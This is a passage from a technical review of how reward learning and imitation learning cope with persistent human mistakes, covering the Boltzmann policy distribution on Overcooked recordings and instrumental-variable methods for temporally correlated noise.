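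Tian, Tomizuka and Sun (2021), in *Learning Human Rewards by Inferring Their Latent Intelligence Levels in Multi-Agent Games*, extended the limit to a whole demonstration by assuming that a driver reasons about other drivers to the same depth throughout, such as "she thinks that I will brake". Their method updates its estimate of that depth with each action and uses the estimate to interpret the whole demonstration when it learns the reward. On real driving data, the resulting rewards explained behaviour better than those from a method that decided in advance which driver would lead and which would follow.

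People can also be limited in what they take into account. In *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning*, a simulated driver decides once, at the start of a drive, which objects to consider, and then drives as if the others did not exist. One selection therefore has to explain the whole drive, just as one reliability has to explain a whole taxi trip. With known rewards and 125 drives from each of 1,000 simulated drivers, the observer estimated a tendency to ignore traffic cones more accurately than a tendency to ignore parked cars. The penalty for hitting a parked car was so large that drivers usually considered parked cars despite their bias.

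Forgetting has similar effects, because a fact stays forgotten until the person checks it again. *More Than Irrational* (Zhu, Katt and Kaski, 2025) simulated people who saw an object, walked down a corridor and had to choose the exit marked with the same object. At every step, each memory of the object had a fixed chance of disappearing. An observer estimated that chance with one set of particles and what the person currently remembered with another. Within 45 steps, the error in the estimated chance fell by 90%. However, the observer already knew what the person wanted. An observer without that knowledge might mistake a forgetful person for one who doesn't care which exit they reach.

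The most direct test of whether planning depth lasts used real people. Kim, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with State-Dependent Foresight for Human Decision-Making*, analysed 52 people in a simulated road-crossing task and 47 in a driving task. They started from adversarial IRL, in which a reward function learns to tell people's actions from those of a computer policy, while the policy learns to earn that reward. They then replaced the single policy with several that looked different distances ahead, and mixed them. The figures below show how often each method's most probable action was the one the person took:

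| Method | Crossing a road | Overtaking cars |
|---|---|---|
| Standard adversarial IRL | 55% | 63% |
| Mixture fixed for each episode | 62% | 68% |
| Mixture varies with the situation | 65% | 72% |
| Behavioural cloning (no reward) | 69% | 79% |

A mixture that stayed fixed during each episode produced most of the improvement in road crossing and about half of it in overtaking. Letting the mixture change during an episode added to the improvement, which suggests that people look further ahead in some situations than in others. In the version that did best among the reward-learning methods, the mixture depends only on the current situation, so it is still an independent-error model.

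The better predictions came with little change in the inferred reward. The correlation between the rewards from standard adversarial IRL and those from Kim and colleagues' method was about 0.75 for crossing and 0.86 for overtaking, fairly close to the correlations between repeated runs of the same method. A large change was less likely because the researchers weighted all planning depths equally when they learned the reward, and only afterwards worked out which depth suited each situation.

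## The cooking game Overcooked: modelling a person's whole policy

The planning models explain lasting mistakes by describing how people plan. Laidlaw and Dragan's Boltzmann policy distribution (BPD) is more general because it does not depend on the cause of a mistake. It assumes only that people behave consistently and that ways of behaving are rarer when they earn less reward. Laidlaw and Dragan tested it mainly on recordings of people playing Overcooked, a video game in which two cooks share a kitchen and deliver soup.

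### One draw for a whole policy

Maximum-entropy IRL makes trajectories with higher rewards exponentially more likely, and the BPD does the same for policies:

p(π) ∝ exp(β J(π)).

Here J(π) is the total reward the person can expect from following policy π, with later rewards counting for less. The person draws one policy and keeps to it. Two people with the same reward and the same β can therefore have different habits, which the Boltzmann rule does not allow.

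An observer can use this distribution as a prior over the person's policy. After each action, the observer multiplies the weight of every policy by the probability that the policy gave to that action. The prediction for the next action is an average over policies with the updated weights:

P(a | s, record) = ∫ π(a | s) × p(π | record) dπ.

A policy covers every state, so an action in one place can change the prediction for another.

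### The commuter's policy

We can work out the example of the commuter with two routes exactly, again with illustrative numbers. Her policy is a single number x, the probability that she takes route A on any given morning. Suppose the observer knows that B is better for her, and that βJ is 2 higher if she always takes B than if she always takes A. Then exp(βJ) is proportional to e^(−2x).

The BPD also needs a base measure, which sets the weight of each policy before the reward comes in. Laidlaw and Dragan used a separate Dirichlet distribution for each state. This is a standard distribution over sets of probabilities that add up to 1. Its parameter α controls how decisive the policies are. A value well below 1 favours policies that nearly always choose the same action in a given state, and a large value favours policies that choose almost evenly. With two options it is the Beta(α, α) distribution.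 For α = 0.2, the value in most of their experiments, the prior density is

p(x) ∝ x^(−0.8) × (1 − x)^(−0.8) × e^(−2x).

The probability of A on the first morning is the average of x, about 0.20. If she takes A, the observer multiplies the density by x, so the probability of A on the second morning is the average of x² divided by the average of x, or about 0.71. Each further morning on A adds another factor of x:

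| Mornings on A so far | Probability of A next, Boltzmann rule | Probability of A next, BPD |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.12 | 0.20 |
| 1 | 0.12 | 0.71 |
| 2 | 0.12 | 0.85 |
| 3 | 0.12 | 0.91 |
| 4 | 0.12 | 0.93 |

An observer can use the same predictions to infer her reward. The probability of four mornings on A is 0.20 × 0.71 × 0.85 × 0.91 ≈ 0.11 if she prefers B (hypothesis 1) and about 0.67 if she prefers A (hypothesis 2). The four mornings are therefore 6.1 times as likely under hypothesis 2, which raises its probability from the earlier prior of 0.1 to 0.40. The observer who assumed independent errors put it at 0.997.

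More mornings on A hardly change this. After ten mornings the probability is 0.43, and it never rises above 0.45, the figure for a commuter who chose once. From a very long record, the observer would learn that she always takes A, but that policy is only e² ≈ 7.4 times as probable under hypothesis 2 as under hypothesis 1.

This limit again assumes that she chose the habit with no more care than a single morning's route. If J covered four mornings at the same β, four trips by route A would give hypothesis 2 a probability of 0.99. In Laidlaw and Dragan's definition, J covers the whole future.

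The order of the trips doesn't affect the observer's prediction, because the observer assumes a fixed policy. If she takes A for four mornings and then B for four, the observer gives A a 45% chance on the ninth morning, the same as if she had alternated. But someone who has just taken B four times in a row may well have changed her habit. *Modeling Latent Partner Strategies for Adaptive Zero-Shot Human-Agent Collaboration* (2025) tested such a change in Overcooked by switching a simulated partner to a different strategy halfway through an episode. The reward fell noticeably in the second half, even though the robot cook was designed to adapt.

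### Choosing α

The value of α affects every one of these figures:

| α | A on the first morning | A after four mornings on A | Probability of hypothesis 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Close to 0 | 0.12 | Close to 1 | 0.45 |
| 0.2 | 0.20 | 0.93 | 0.40 |
| 1 | 0.34 | 0.79 | 0.29 |
| Very large | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.10 |

A very large α describes a commuter who tosses a coin every morning regardless of what she wants, not one who follows the Boltzmann rule. Her trips carry no information about her reward. An observer who sets α too high will therefore learn too little from behaviour and underestimate how consistent people are.

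Laidlaw and Dragan compared α = 0.2 with α = 1 on recordings of real players, and the lower value gave better predictions in all three kitchens they studied. This supports their view that people are consistent, but two values are too few to find the best one. The best value could also differ between tasks.

The base measure treats each state separately, so any link between habits in different places has to come from the reward. Laidlaw and Dragan point out that people tend to do similar things in similar situations, but nothing in the formula makes a cyclist who turns left at the bakery more likely to turn left at a similar junction elsewhere. The neural network they used to approximate the BPD may add some of this similarity, since such networks often give similar outputs for similar inputs.

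### Approximating the distribution

A kitchen has too many states for an exact calculation, so Laidlaw and Dragan trained a neural network to generate policies. Its inputs are the current state and a latent vector z, a list of random numbers drawn from bell curves. Each z corresponds to one policy, so keeping the same z for a whole episode simulates a player with fixed habits. For Overcooked, z contained 1,000 numbers, and the two simulated cooks in a kitchen shared one z.

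The aim of training is to bring the network's distribution over policies, q, as close as possible to the BPD. The Kullback–Leibler divergence between them is

KL(q, BPD) = log Z − average of βJ(π) − entropy of q,

where the average is over policies drawn from q, and Z is the constant that makes the BPD's probabilities add up to 1. Z does not depend on the network, so training only has to maximise the average of βJ plus the entropy. The first term favours policies that earn a high reward and the second favours variety.

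A standard reinforcement-learning algorithm can improve J by playing the game. The entropy of a distribution over such complicated objects is much harder to estimate, so Laidlaw and Dragan trained a second network, called a discriminator, to tell the first network's policies from random policies drawn from the base measure. It gives each policy a score d(π), and the best possible score is

d(π) = log(q(π) / p_base(π)).

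The average score d(π) over policies drawn from q is the divergence of q from the base measure, and the entropy is a constant minus this divergence. The policy network can therefore maximise the average of βJ(π) − d(π). This average is high when the policies earn high rewards and are otherwise hard to distinguish from random ones.

Training of this kind is often unstable. The discriminator classified each policy from only ten states and actions, because with more it could separate the two kinds of policy too easily, which destabilized training. It therefore could not directly detect habits that show up only over longer stretches of play.

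### Updating on a player's actions

Laidlaw and Dragan tried two ways of updating the prediction during an episode. In the first, the observer keeps a bell curve for each number in z. After every action, it adjusts the centres and widths of these curves to fit the record better without moving too far from the prior. This method is slow and treats the numbers in z as independent. It also cannot represent the belief that a player has one of two quite different habits but nothing in between.

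The second method predicts a player's next action directly from everything that has happened so far in the episode, without estimating z. Laidlaw and Dragan drew 50,000 policies, played one episode with each, and trained a transformer, a network that predicts sequences, to make these predictions. To predict well, the transformer has to learn how early actions reveal a player's habits. It predicted real people's actions better than the first method did.

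### Apples and obstacles

In the first experiment, a simulated person on a small grid carries apples from a tree to a basket, walking round an obstacle on the way. z had only two numbers, and the network learned to use one for the direction round the obstacle on the way out and the other for the direction on the way back, although nobody had specified that it should represent these habits.

Each simulated person had a usual direction for each half of the trip. A consistency setting determined how often the person took it, from half the time (choosing at random) to every time. The BPD predicted the most consistent people particularly well, but it also predicted the random choosers better than Boltzmann rationality did. These people never turned back halfway, and the probability of turning back soon fell in the BPD's predictions but not in the Boltzmann model's. Part of the BPD's advantage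 therefore didn't depend on people preferring one side of the obstacle.

### Real players in three kitchens

Micah Carroll and colleagues had recorded pairs of people playing Overcooked for about three minutes at a time. Laidlaw and Dragan used recordings from three kitchen layouts, called Cramped Room, Coordination Ring and Forced Coordination. At each step, a model predicted which of six actions the player would take next. The measure was cross-entropy, the average of the penalty −log P used earlier for the commuter, which is large when the model gives a low probability to the action the player took.

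They compared the BPD with three other models:

- behavioural cloning, which had learned from other people's recordings in the same kitchen;
- a near-optimal policy that had learned by playing with copies of itself;
- a Boltzmann-rational policy, which, like the BPD, used the game's known reward and no human recordings.

In all three kitchens, the near-optimal policy and Boltzmann rationality predicted people no better than random guessing. The BPD with the transformer did nearly as well as behavioural cloning. In one example from each kitchen, a player came back to the same position several times and kept making the same poor move. The BPD learned to predict that move, while the Boltzmann model kept predicting a different one.

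A Boltzmann policy with β = 0 is random guessing, so a β fitted to the players could not have done worse than chance on the data used to fit it. Laidlaw and Dragan instead used β = 10 for both models, the lowest value at which simulated players still earned a worthwhile reward. The comparison with random guessing shows that the Boltzmann model's predictions were badly overconfident at that setting, but not how well the model would do with a fitted β.

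Most of the recorded actions were also "stay", which does nothing. A three-minute game has about 1,200 steps, or nearly seven a second, which is probably faster than most people can choose and press keys. A model can therefore score well by predicting "stay" most of the time. Laidlaw and Dragan tested this by training the transformer on completely random policies, with no information about the reward. When all actions were counted, it predicted about as well as both the BPD and behavioural cloning.

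With the "stay" actions left out, the random-policy model predicted poorly and Boltzmann rationality improved. The BPD and behavioural cloning still did better than Boltzmann rationality, although the BPD's most probable action was right slightly less often than behavioural cloning's. This comparison is better evidence for the BPD than the main result because it concerns the moves people chose to make. It also shows that knowing the reward helped.

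Unlike behavioural cloning, the BPD could adapt to each player during the episode. To isolate this advantage, Laidlaw and Dragan also tested a version of behavioural cloning that learned only from the current player. It generally did worse than both the BPD and ordinary behavioural cloning. They did not test a version that first learned from other people's recordings and then adapted to the current player.

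Such a model might have been a stronger baseline. Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025), in *AssistanceZero*, recorded five people building houses in the game Minecraft. Behavioural cloning predicted their actions better when it used the history of the episode than when it used only the current state. The researchers suggest that a model with memory can represent a mixture of different people's policies, as the BPD does, although their model learns the mixture from recordings rather than from the reward.

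### A simulated partner

Laidlaw and Dragan also tested whether robots cook better when trained with a better model of people. They trained one robot to work with the Boltzmann-rational policy and others to work with policies drawn from the BPD. They compared these with other robots, including one trained to work with a behavioural-cloning model of people.

The BPD robots did better than the Boltzmann one in all three kitchens. They came close to the robot that had trained with the behavioural-cloning model, but did not outperform it in every kitchen. Giving a BPD robot a memory of its partner's actions made little difference, which is surprising because only a robot with memory can recognise a partner's habits and adapt to them. Laidlaw and Dragan suggest that robots with memory may be harder to train. Another possibility is that the BPD robots did well because they had practised with many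 kinds of partner.

The partner in these tests was another behavioural-cloning policy rather than a person. It was trained on separate recordings and chose each action from the current state alone. Such a policy averages the habits of the people it learned from. If half of them always go left round a counter and half always go right, it makes a new random choice at each visit. Because these choices are independent, this was a poor test of adapting to persistent mistakes.

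*Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (2023) compared recordings of people in Overcooked with games played by behavioural-cloning models, and found that the models did not cover the full range of human behaviour. This is another reason to be cautious about tests with simulated partners, but they still have some value, because Carroll and colleagues had found that their results correlated well with results with people. *Learning to Cooperate with Humans using Generative Agents* (2024) used real players as its main test. It also represents each partner by a latent vector, but learns the possible partners from recorded play instead of deriving them from a reward. Such a model can represent lasting habits, but it provides no direct way to infer what a partner wants.

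### From prediction to reward

Laidlaw and Dragan gave the model the reward in all their experiments. They argue that if Boltzmann rationality cannot explain behaviour even when the reward is known, it cannot recover the correct reward from behaviour alone. The BPD predicts behaviour better, so it should also improve reward learning, which they left to future work.

The argument is plausible, but Kim and colleagues' better predictions of road users came with little change in the inferred reward.

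If the reward is unknown but fairly simple, Laidlaw and Dragan suggest first estimating it by ordinary IRL from a little data in other environments. Standard IRL methods assume independent errors, so using one here would bring that assumption back, and the observer could mistake habits for preferences.

An observer can invert the BPD directly, as the commuter example shows. For each candidate reward, the observer trains a BPD and a transformer, then multiplies the predicted probabilities of the recorded actions. But with Laidlaw and Dragan's settings for Overcooked, one reward in one kitchen takes 50 million steps of simulated play, or nearly three months of continuous play. Comparing 100 rewards this way would take 5 billion steps. A single network that also took the reward as an input might require less computation.

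An observer could instead use the formula for the BPD, but this requires Z. When training for one known reward, Z is a constant and drops out. When comparing rewards it does not, because

p(R | π) ∝ p(R) × exp(β J_R(π)) / Z(R),

and calculating Z(R) means adding up the weights of all possible policies under reward R. *Reward Learning with Intractable Normalizing Functions* (2023) deals with a similar difficulty for robots that learn from whole trajectories, where the corresponding term is an integral over every possible trajectory.

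One way round the problem is to replace log Z(R) with β times the highest J that any policy could achieve under R. The weight of a reward then depends on the gap between the person's policy and the best one:

p(R | π) ∝ p(R) × exp(−β × (best J_R − J_R(π))).

For a commuter who always takes A, the gap is zero under hypothesis 2, and β times the gap is 2 under hypothesis 1. The odds therefore change by a factor of e², which is also the limit under the BPD.

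Dimitrakakis and Rothkopf (2011), in *Bayesian multitask inverse reinforcement learning*, used a similar idea more than ten years before the BPD. They considered it more natural to state a belief about how close to optimal a person is than to assume a particular rule for choosing actions. Their method first infers which policies could have produced the demonstrations. For each policy, it then gives more weight to rewards under which that policy is close to optimal. In a simulated task with five states, the method used long demonstrations much more efficiently than one that assumed Boltzmann choices.

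No published work from 2023 to 2026 seems to have used the BPD itself to recover rewards. Lerner planned to compare how well the BPD and state-dependent rationality predict the Overcooked players, but did not do so. *Rational Inverse Reasoning* has a related structure, because it applies the Boltzmann rule to a whole strategy and favours strategies that a person could carry out reliably. But it aims to infer what task a robot should perform, not how much a person values different outcomes.

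The closest test of reward recovery is in *Inference of Altruism and Intrinsic Rewards in Multi-Agent Systems* (Villin and Dimitrakakis, 2025), which develops the 2011 idea to infer what each of several agents wants and how much each cares about the others. Its most successful method first inferred the agents' policies, then judged each reward by how far those policies were from Boltzmann-rational responses to the other agents. In random three-player games, Villin and Dimitrakakis compared this method with one that assumed from the start that the agents followed the Boltzmann rule. The policy-first method's error in the rewards was about 30% smaller when both methods saw the agents in four different groups, but about four times as large when both saw only one group.

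Another experiment simulated three chefs in a kitchen based on Overcooked, with two working at a time. On a scale where random guessing scores 1, the policy-first method's error in the rewards was 0.016 when given data from all three pairs and 0.225 when given data from one. An existing method given data from only one pair had an error of 0.330. Most of the improvement therefore came from observing the chefs with different partners.

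These results do not show what happens when mistakes persist, because the simulated agents all followed a Boltzmann rule and made independent errors. Villin and Dimitrakakis also acknowledge that their measures of suboptimality may not capture human irrationality.

Laidlaw and colleagues tested an assistant with real people in Minecraft. The assistant had to work out from a person's actions which house they were building, and help them build it. The researchers compared eight models of people, none of which was a BPD. One of the two purely reward-based models, which approximated Boltzmann rationality, had a cross-entropy of 12.2 on recordings of people building alone, compared with 1.9 for the best behavioural-cloning model. They trained the final assistant with a model that combined imitation with planning. Participants rated this assistant's helpfulness at 3.1 out of 5, compared with 1.7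 for an assistant trained to imitate a human helper. These results suggest that recordings of people can be worth collecting even when the reward function is easy to write down.

### Expensive habits

Laidlaw and Dragan note that the BPD, like Boltzmann rationality, may work badly for people who are far from optimal. Suppose, for example, that route A gives the commuter five units less reward than the other route, rather than one unit less, so that the gap in βJ is 10. An observer who knows this gives A a probability of only 0.02 on the first morning. After four mornings on A, the prediction rises to only 0.55, compared with 0.93 when the difference was one unit.

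If the observer doesn't know her reward, the result is worse. Suppose hypothesis 2 is now that A is worth five units more to her than B, with the same prior of 0.1. Four mornings on A raise its probability to 0.997, the same figure the independent-error observer reached for a habit that lost her little reward. A longer record could multiply the odds by as much as e¹⁰, or about 22,000.

The BPD therefore protects least against the habits that lose people the most reward. An observer could lower β to make these habits more plausible, but the same β applies to every policy, so the simulated people would perform badly in general. In Overcooked, Laidlaw and Dragan could not lower β below 10 without the simulated cooks earning almost no reward.

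## Wind and sticky brakes: disturbances that carry over into the next state

The habits in Overcooked came from the players, but something outside a person, such as wind or a sticky brake pedal, can also push several recorded actions in a row away from what she intended. Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2022) studied such disturbances in *Causal Imitation Learning under Temporally Correlated Noise*. Their main example is a pilot trying to fly a quadcopter in a straight line on a windy day.

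When a gust lasts into the next step, it has already moved the drone, so the state the pilot responds to and the error in her next recorded action share a cause. In the recorded data, a drone to the left of the line tends to return more slowly than the pilot intends, or even to move further left. Behavioural cloning, which learns a policy by predicting each recorded action from the state, copies that pattern as if the pilot had chosen it. The learned policy then strays further from the line than she did. Swamy and colleagues suggest that this may be one reason policies trained on demonstrations often get stuck repeating an action.

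They also give examples from outside flying. The price a company charges depends on the profit margin a manager chose, but also on the cost of raw materials, which may stay high for a while. When software helps a person steer, the recorded action mixes her command with the software's assistance.

### Why more flights don't help

A simple version of the pilot's problem has an exact solution. The noise below has the form that Swamy and colleagues use, but the example and its numbers are not theirs. Let s be the drone's distance to the right of the line, in metres, and a its movement to the right during one step:

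- s(t + 1) = s(t) + a(t)
- a(t) = −k s(t) + u(t) + u(t − 1)

At each step the pilot tries to correct a fraction k of the drone's distance from the line. The gusts u are independent, with mean zero and variance σ², and each moves the drone for two steps. The gust u(t − 1) is part of a(t) and also of s(t), because it was blowing during the previous movement. The covariance between the state and the error is therefore σ² instead of zero.

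How much this matters depends on V, the variance of the drone's position. Putting the second equation into the first gives s(t + 1) = (1 − k) s(t) + u(t) + u(t − 1). In the long run V is the same at every step, so

V = (1 − k)² V + 2σ² + 2(1 − k)σ²,

which simplifies to V = 2σ² / k. A regression of the recorded movement on the position then gives a slope of

−k + σ² / V = −k + k/2 = −k/2.

The pilot appears to correct half as strongly as she does. Suppose k is 0.6 and the drone is one metre to the right of the line. The pilot aims to move it 0.6 metres back. But the gust that helped push it there is still blowing, and on average it pushes the drone another 0.3 metres to the right. The recorded movement therefore averages only 0.3 metres back.

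This calculation already uses exact long-run averages, so recording more flights would not change the answer. The errors don't cancel out over many visits to the same place, as errors unrelated to position would, because the drone is usually on the right when the wind has been blowing to the right. A copy that flew in the same wind with k = 0.3 would have twice the variance in position, so it would typically stray about 41% further from the line.

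### A pilot who seems not to mind

The damage to an inferred reward can be much greater. Suppose the pilot minimises the long-run average of qs² + rc², where c is the correction she intends, q is the penalty for being off course and r the penalty for effort. She weights later penalties as much as earlier ones and treats the gusts as unpredictable.

Control engineers call this a linear quadratic regulator. Its best policy has the form c = −ks. To find k, let Ps² be the cost of starting at distance s rather than on the line, including all later costs. The pilot chooses c to minimise rc² + P(s + c)², which gives k = P / (P + r). For the costs to be consistent from one step to the next, P must also equal q + rk² + P(1 − k)². Eliminating P leaves

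q / r = k² / (1 − k).

With the true k of 0.6, q/r is 0.9. With the estimated k of 0.3, it is about 0.13, so staying on course seems to matter only a seventh as much as it actually does.

Applying maximum-causal-entropy IRL directly to the flights gives the same figure. The model's policy here is a normal distribution with mean −ks, and the formula for k is the same. If the scale of the reward is a free parameter, choosing the reward that makes the recorded actions most probable amounts to running the same regression.

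*Inverse optimal control for averaged cost per stage linear quadratic regulators* (Zhang and Ringh, 2023) addresses the general version of this inverse problem. Its method allows for noise in both the system and the observations, but assumes that the noise is independent over time. That assumption matters for the pilot as well as the observer, because if she noticed that gusts last, she would start to compensate for them, and −ks would no longer be her best policy.

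### An earlier position as an instrument

Economists have a standard remedy for inputs that share a hidden cause with the outcome, which Swamy and colleagues trace back to Philip Wright's work in 1928. They look for an instrument, a variable that affects the input but has no connection with the hidden cause. In the pilot's case the input is the present position, the outcome is the recorded movement and the hidden cause is the lingering gust. The drone's previous position, s(t − 1), meets the three conditions for an instrument:

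- *It is independent of the hidden cause.* The drone reached its previous position before the gust u(t − 1) began.
- *It affects the outcome only through the input.* The pilot responds to where the drone is now, so its earlier position matters only because it influences the present one.
- *It is related to the input.* With k = 0.6, the correlation between successive positions is 0.7.

The observer can now group the records by previous position. When the drone was one metre to the right a step ago, it is on average 0.7 metres to the right now, and its recorded movement averages −0.42 metres. The gusts in that movement average zero within the group, so the pilot's response must be −0.42 / 0.7 = −0.6 per metre. In general, dividing the covariance of s(t − 1) and a(t) by the covariance of s(t − 1) and s(t) gives exactly −k.

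### DoubIL and ResiduIL

A single ratio isn't enough to estimate a neural-network policy, but the aim is the same. Swamy and colleagues look for a policy π for which the error a(t) − π(s(t)) averages zero for every value of the previous state, and they propose two ways to find it.

DoubIL needs a simulator of the environment, and works as follows:

1. Clone the demonstrations in the ordinary way. The resulting policy is biased, but it correctly describes how the drone tends to move from each position, wind included.
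2. Start the simulator from each recorded state, draw an action from the cloned policy and see where it leads. The simulated next state contains a newly drawn disturbance instead of the gust that affected the next recorded action.
3. Fit a second policy that predicts the next recorded actions from the simulated states.

The last step has to average over several simulated states. In the pilot example, an ordinary regression with one simulated position per record would give a slope of −0.29, slightly worse than cloning, because a single simulated position is only a rough guide to where the drone was. The paper's short listing of DoubIL describes this kind of regression, but in the experiments Swamy and colleagues avoided the problem by averaging over four or eight simulated states and using separate draws for the two averages that the calculation multiplies together.

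ResiduIL uses only the recorded data. It trains the policy against a second network, f, which receives the previous state. The policy tries to minimise, and f to maximise, the average of

2 (a(t) − π(s(t))) f(s(t − 1)) − f(s(t − 1))².

The best f uses the previous state to predict the policy's average error. With that f, the expression equals the average square of the predicted error, so the policy does best when the previous state doesn't help predict its errors. In the pilot example, f predicts an error of −0.21 for every metre of previous distance from the line if the policy is −0.3s, and an error of zero if the policy is −0.6s.

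### A lander, a half-cheetah and an ant

Swamy and colleagues tested both methods on three simulated tasks: landing a spacecraft (LunarLander) and controlling two robots (HalfCheetah and Ant). For each task, they trained an expert policy by reinforcement learning and added Gaussian noise to its actions, part of it new at each step and part carried over from the previous step. The standard deviation was 0.5 for LunarLander, 3 for HalfCheetah and 2 for Ant. They also removed the lander's legs because the recorded state did not include the leg joints.

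They ran each test four times and reported the results as graphs. In all three tasks, DoubIL and ResiduIL came closer than cloning to the actions the expert had intended. With enough data, both nearly matched the expert's performance on HalfCheetah and Ant. On LunarLander, their advantage over cloning was clearest with few demonstrations. This is a little surprising, because using an instrument usually makes estimates less precise, and the bias in cloning should stand out most when data are plentiful.

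The same comparison can be used to check for lasting noise. Swamy and colleagues prove that, with exact estimates, the cloned policy minus the corrected one equals the average lasting noise in each state. For the pilot, the difference is −0.3s − (−0.6s) = 0.3s, the 0.3 metres per metre that the wind contributed. If the two policies differ greatly in a large dataset, lasting noise is probably present, and its influence is strongest in the states where they differ most. But the check requires a valid instrument.

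### When the wind lasts longer

If each gust moves the drone for three steps, u(t − 2) is part of both the previous position and the present movement. The previous position is then no longer independent of the hidden cause, and the observer has to use the position two steps back. For gusts that last even longer, the observer has to go back further. With a true k of 0.6, the exact long-run estimates are:

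| Actions each gust affects | k from cloning | k using the previous position | k using the latest valid position | Correlation of that position with the present one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.70 |
| 3 | 0.19 | 0.39 | 0.60 | 0.49 |
| 5 | 0.10 | 0.21 | 0.60 | 0.29 |
| 10 | 0.05 | 0.09 | 0.60 | 0.13 |

With enough data, a valid instrument always gives the right answer, but it becomes weaker as the noise lasts longer. Other things being equal, an observer whose instrument has a correlation of 0.13 needs nearly 30 times as much data as one whose instrument has a correlation of 0.70 for an equally precise estimate.

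The same problem appears in Swamy and colleagues' performance guarantee. They prove that the learned policy loses at most c × κ × ε × T² in reward, where T is the number of steps, c depends on the noise, and ε is the size of the error that remains predictable from the instrument. The factor κ is the largest possible ratio between a policy's full error and this predictable part. For the pilot, κ is 1 divided by the correlation in the table, so it rises from 1.4 to 7.6. The guarantee also assumes that the learned policy will face the same kind of noise as the expert.

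Using the previous state as the instrument by default can therefore go wrong. Zeng, Nie and colleagues (2025) found in *Confounded Causal Imitation Learning with Instrumental Variables* that DoubIL and ResiduIL did much worse when the noise affected three actions instead of two. Their own method tries each earlier state in turn as the instrument, tests whether the remaining errors are independent of it, and accepts the first state that passes.

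In their simulations of the same three tasks, with noise lasting several steps, the test eventually picked the right state more than 80% of the time. But it would not work for the pilot if the gusts followed a bell curve. Fitting with an instrument already makes the remaining errors uncorrelated with it, and when all the variables jointly follow a bell curve, uncorrelated variables are also independent. Every earlier position would therefore pass the test, whether or not it was a valid instrument.

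The policies that Zeng and colleagues trained with the chosen states did better than cloning, DoubIL and ResiduIL. They also did better without lasting noise, when there was no such bias to remove, so part of their advantage must have another source.

If a steady wind blows throughout a flight, it influences every earlier position, so there is no valid instrument. The drone settles where the pilot's correction exactly cancels the wind. Across many flights in different steady winds, it hovers at different distances from the line, but its recorded movement there is always zero. Cloning then gives k = 0, and so does using any earlier position from the hovering part of the flight as an instrument. The observer concludes that the pilot doesn't care about the line, and because the two methods agree, the check for lasting noise doesn't detect the problem.

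If the pilot herself always pulls slightly to one side, every flight settles at the same distance from the line, and that position looks like where she wants to be.

*Causal Imitation Learning under Expert-Observable and Expert-Unobservable Confounding* (Shao, Kleine Buening and Kwiatkowska, 2025) rules out such cases by assuming that noise at distant steps is independent. The paper notes that without this assumption, an observer cannot distinguish the noise from what the expert intended. The observer also has to supply an upper limit on how long the noise lasts, and generally cannot confirm that limit from the data.

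To see how much a wrong limit matters, Shao and colleagues simulated noise that lasted ten steps and gave their method shorter limits. They scored the learned policies on a scale where a random policy gets 0 and the undisturbed expert gets 1:

| Assumed duration | HalfCheetah | Setting ticket prices |
|---|---|---|
| 10 steps (correct) | 0.72 | 0.62 |
| 8 steps | 0.72 | 0.55 |
| 6 steps | 0.69 | 0.39 |
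| 5 steps | 0.35 | 0.32 |
| 1 step | 0.09 | 0.07 |

Guessing slightly too low did little harm on HalfCheetah, but the score halved when the guess dropped from six steps to five. Guessing too high keeps the instrument valid but weakens it.

### What the expert could see

So far, the pilot has known nothing about the wind beyond its effect on the drone. Shao and colleagues' main contribution is a framework that separates unrecorded causes the expert knows about from those the expert doesn't. In their ticket-pricing example, airline staff know about seasonal demand and special events, which are missing from the record but help explain the profit margin the staff choose. Operating costs also affect the final price, but they are noise because the staff don't know them when they set the margin.

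DML-IL gives its policy the recent history as input, because past prices and profits contain clues about demand. It uses only the older part of that history as an instrument, to remove the influence of operating costs.

In simulated pricing, DML-IL performed best, especially when the noise lasted only one step. Cloning did little better than random choice, even when it used the history. ResiduIL removed much of the noise but could not adapt to demand. When the noise lasted 20 steps, DML-IL barely outperformed ResiduIL, because a history that ended 20 steps ago contains little information about current demand.

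The distinction also matters for reward inference, because a price rise is evidence about what the airline wants if staff raise prices before a holiday, but not if prices rise because of a fuel bill the staff haven't seen.

Swamy and colleagues, like Shao and colleagues, assume that the noise simply adds to the intended action. The survey *Causal Machine Learning* (2022) describes this as a stronger assumption than related methods make. The assumption suits a steady push from the wind, but sticky brakes might halve the effect of every press on the pedal. Shao and colleagues acknowledge that their method does not suit every setting, especially healthcare, where hidden causes often have more complicated effects.

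*Causal Imitation Learning Under Measurement Error and Distribution Shift* (Bo and Ghassami, 2026) presents a method that uses imperfect measurements of the hidden cause rather than requiring an earlier state free of it. In one example, a driver can feel how well the tyres grip the road, but the record contains only related readings such as wheel slip. The method estimates which action the expert would take most often in a given state, across the range of hidden conditions. In tests on partly simulated hospital records, it handled changes in conditions between training and use better than cloning did.

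### Pauses in human demonstrations

Swamy and colleagues, Zeng and colleagues, and Shao and colleagues all tested their methods on noise they had added to a computer's actions. Real demonstrations also contain behaviour that persists over time, though not always in the form these methods assume. Lazzati, Stachowicz and colleagues (2026), in *Why Does Action Chunking Improve Behavioral Cloning Performance in Robotic Control?*, analysed 50 human demonstrations of each of 90 simulated robot-arm tasks. The image from ten steps earlier predicted a person's action better than the current image did. If people had responded only to what the current image showed, it should have predicted their actions at least as well.

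Pauses were one cause. People using the arm to open a drawer stopped for several steps at the handle before pulling. The image hardly changes during such a pause, so a policy that uses only the current image can't base its action on how long it has waited. It gives some probability to waiting and some to moving at every step, so it can't reproduce a pause of a fixed length.

*Learning Fine-Grained Bimanual Manipulation with Low-Cost Hardware* (2023) describes a practical remedy called action chunking, in which the policy chooses several actions at once and carries them out in order. In Lazzati and colleagues' tests, policies that chose one action at a time from the current image completed 69% of tasks, while those that used action chunking completed 89%. Policies that chose each action from an earlier image did best, at 94%.

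These figures don't measure how much harm persistence does, because the tasks where chunking helped most were not the ones where people's behaviour depended most on the past. Lazzati and colleagues attribute part of the improvement instead to the fact that older images reflect fewer of the policy's own accumulated mistakes.

Pauses can also make the previous state invalid as an instrument, even if there is no wind. If a person's next action depends on how long she has already waited, earlier states affect it directly as well as through the present state, which violates the second condition for an instrument.

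### From a corrected policy to a reward

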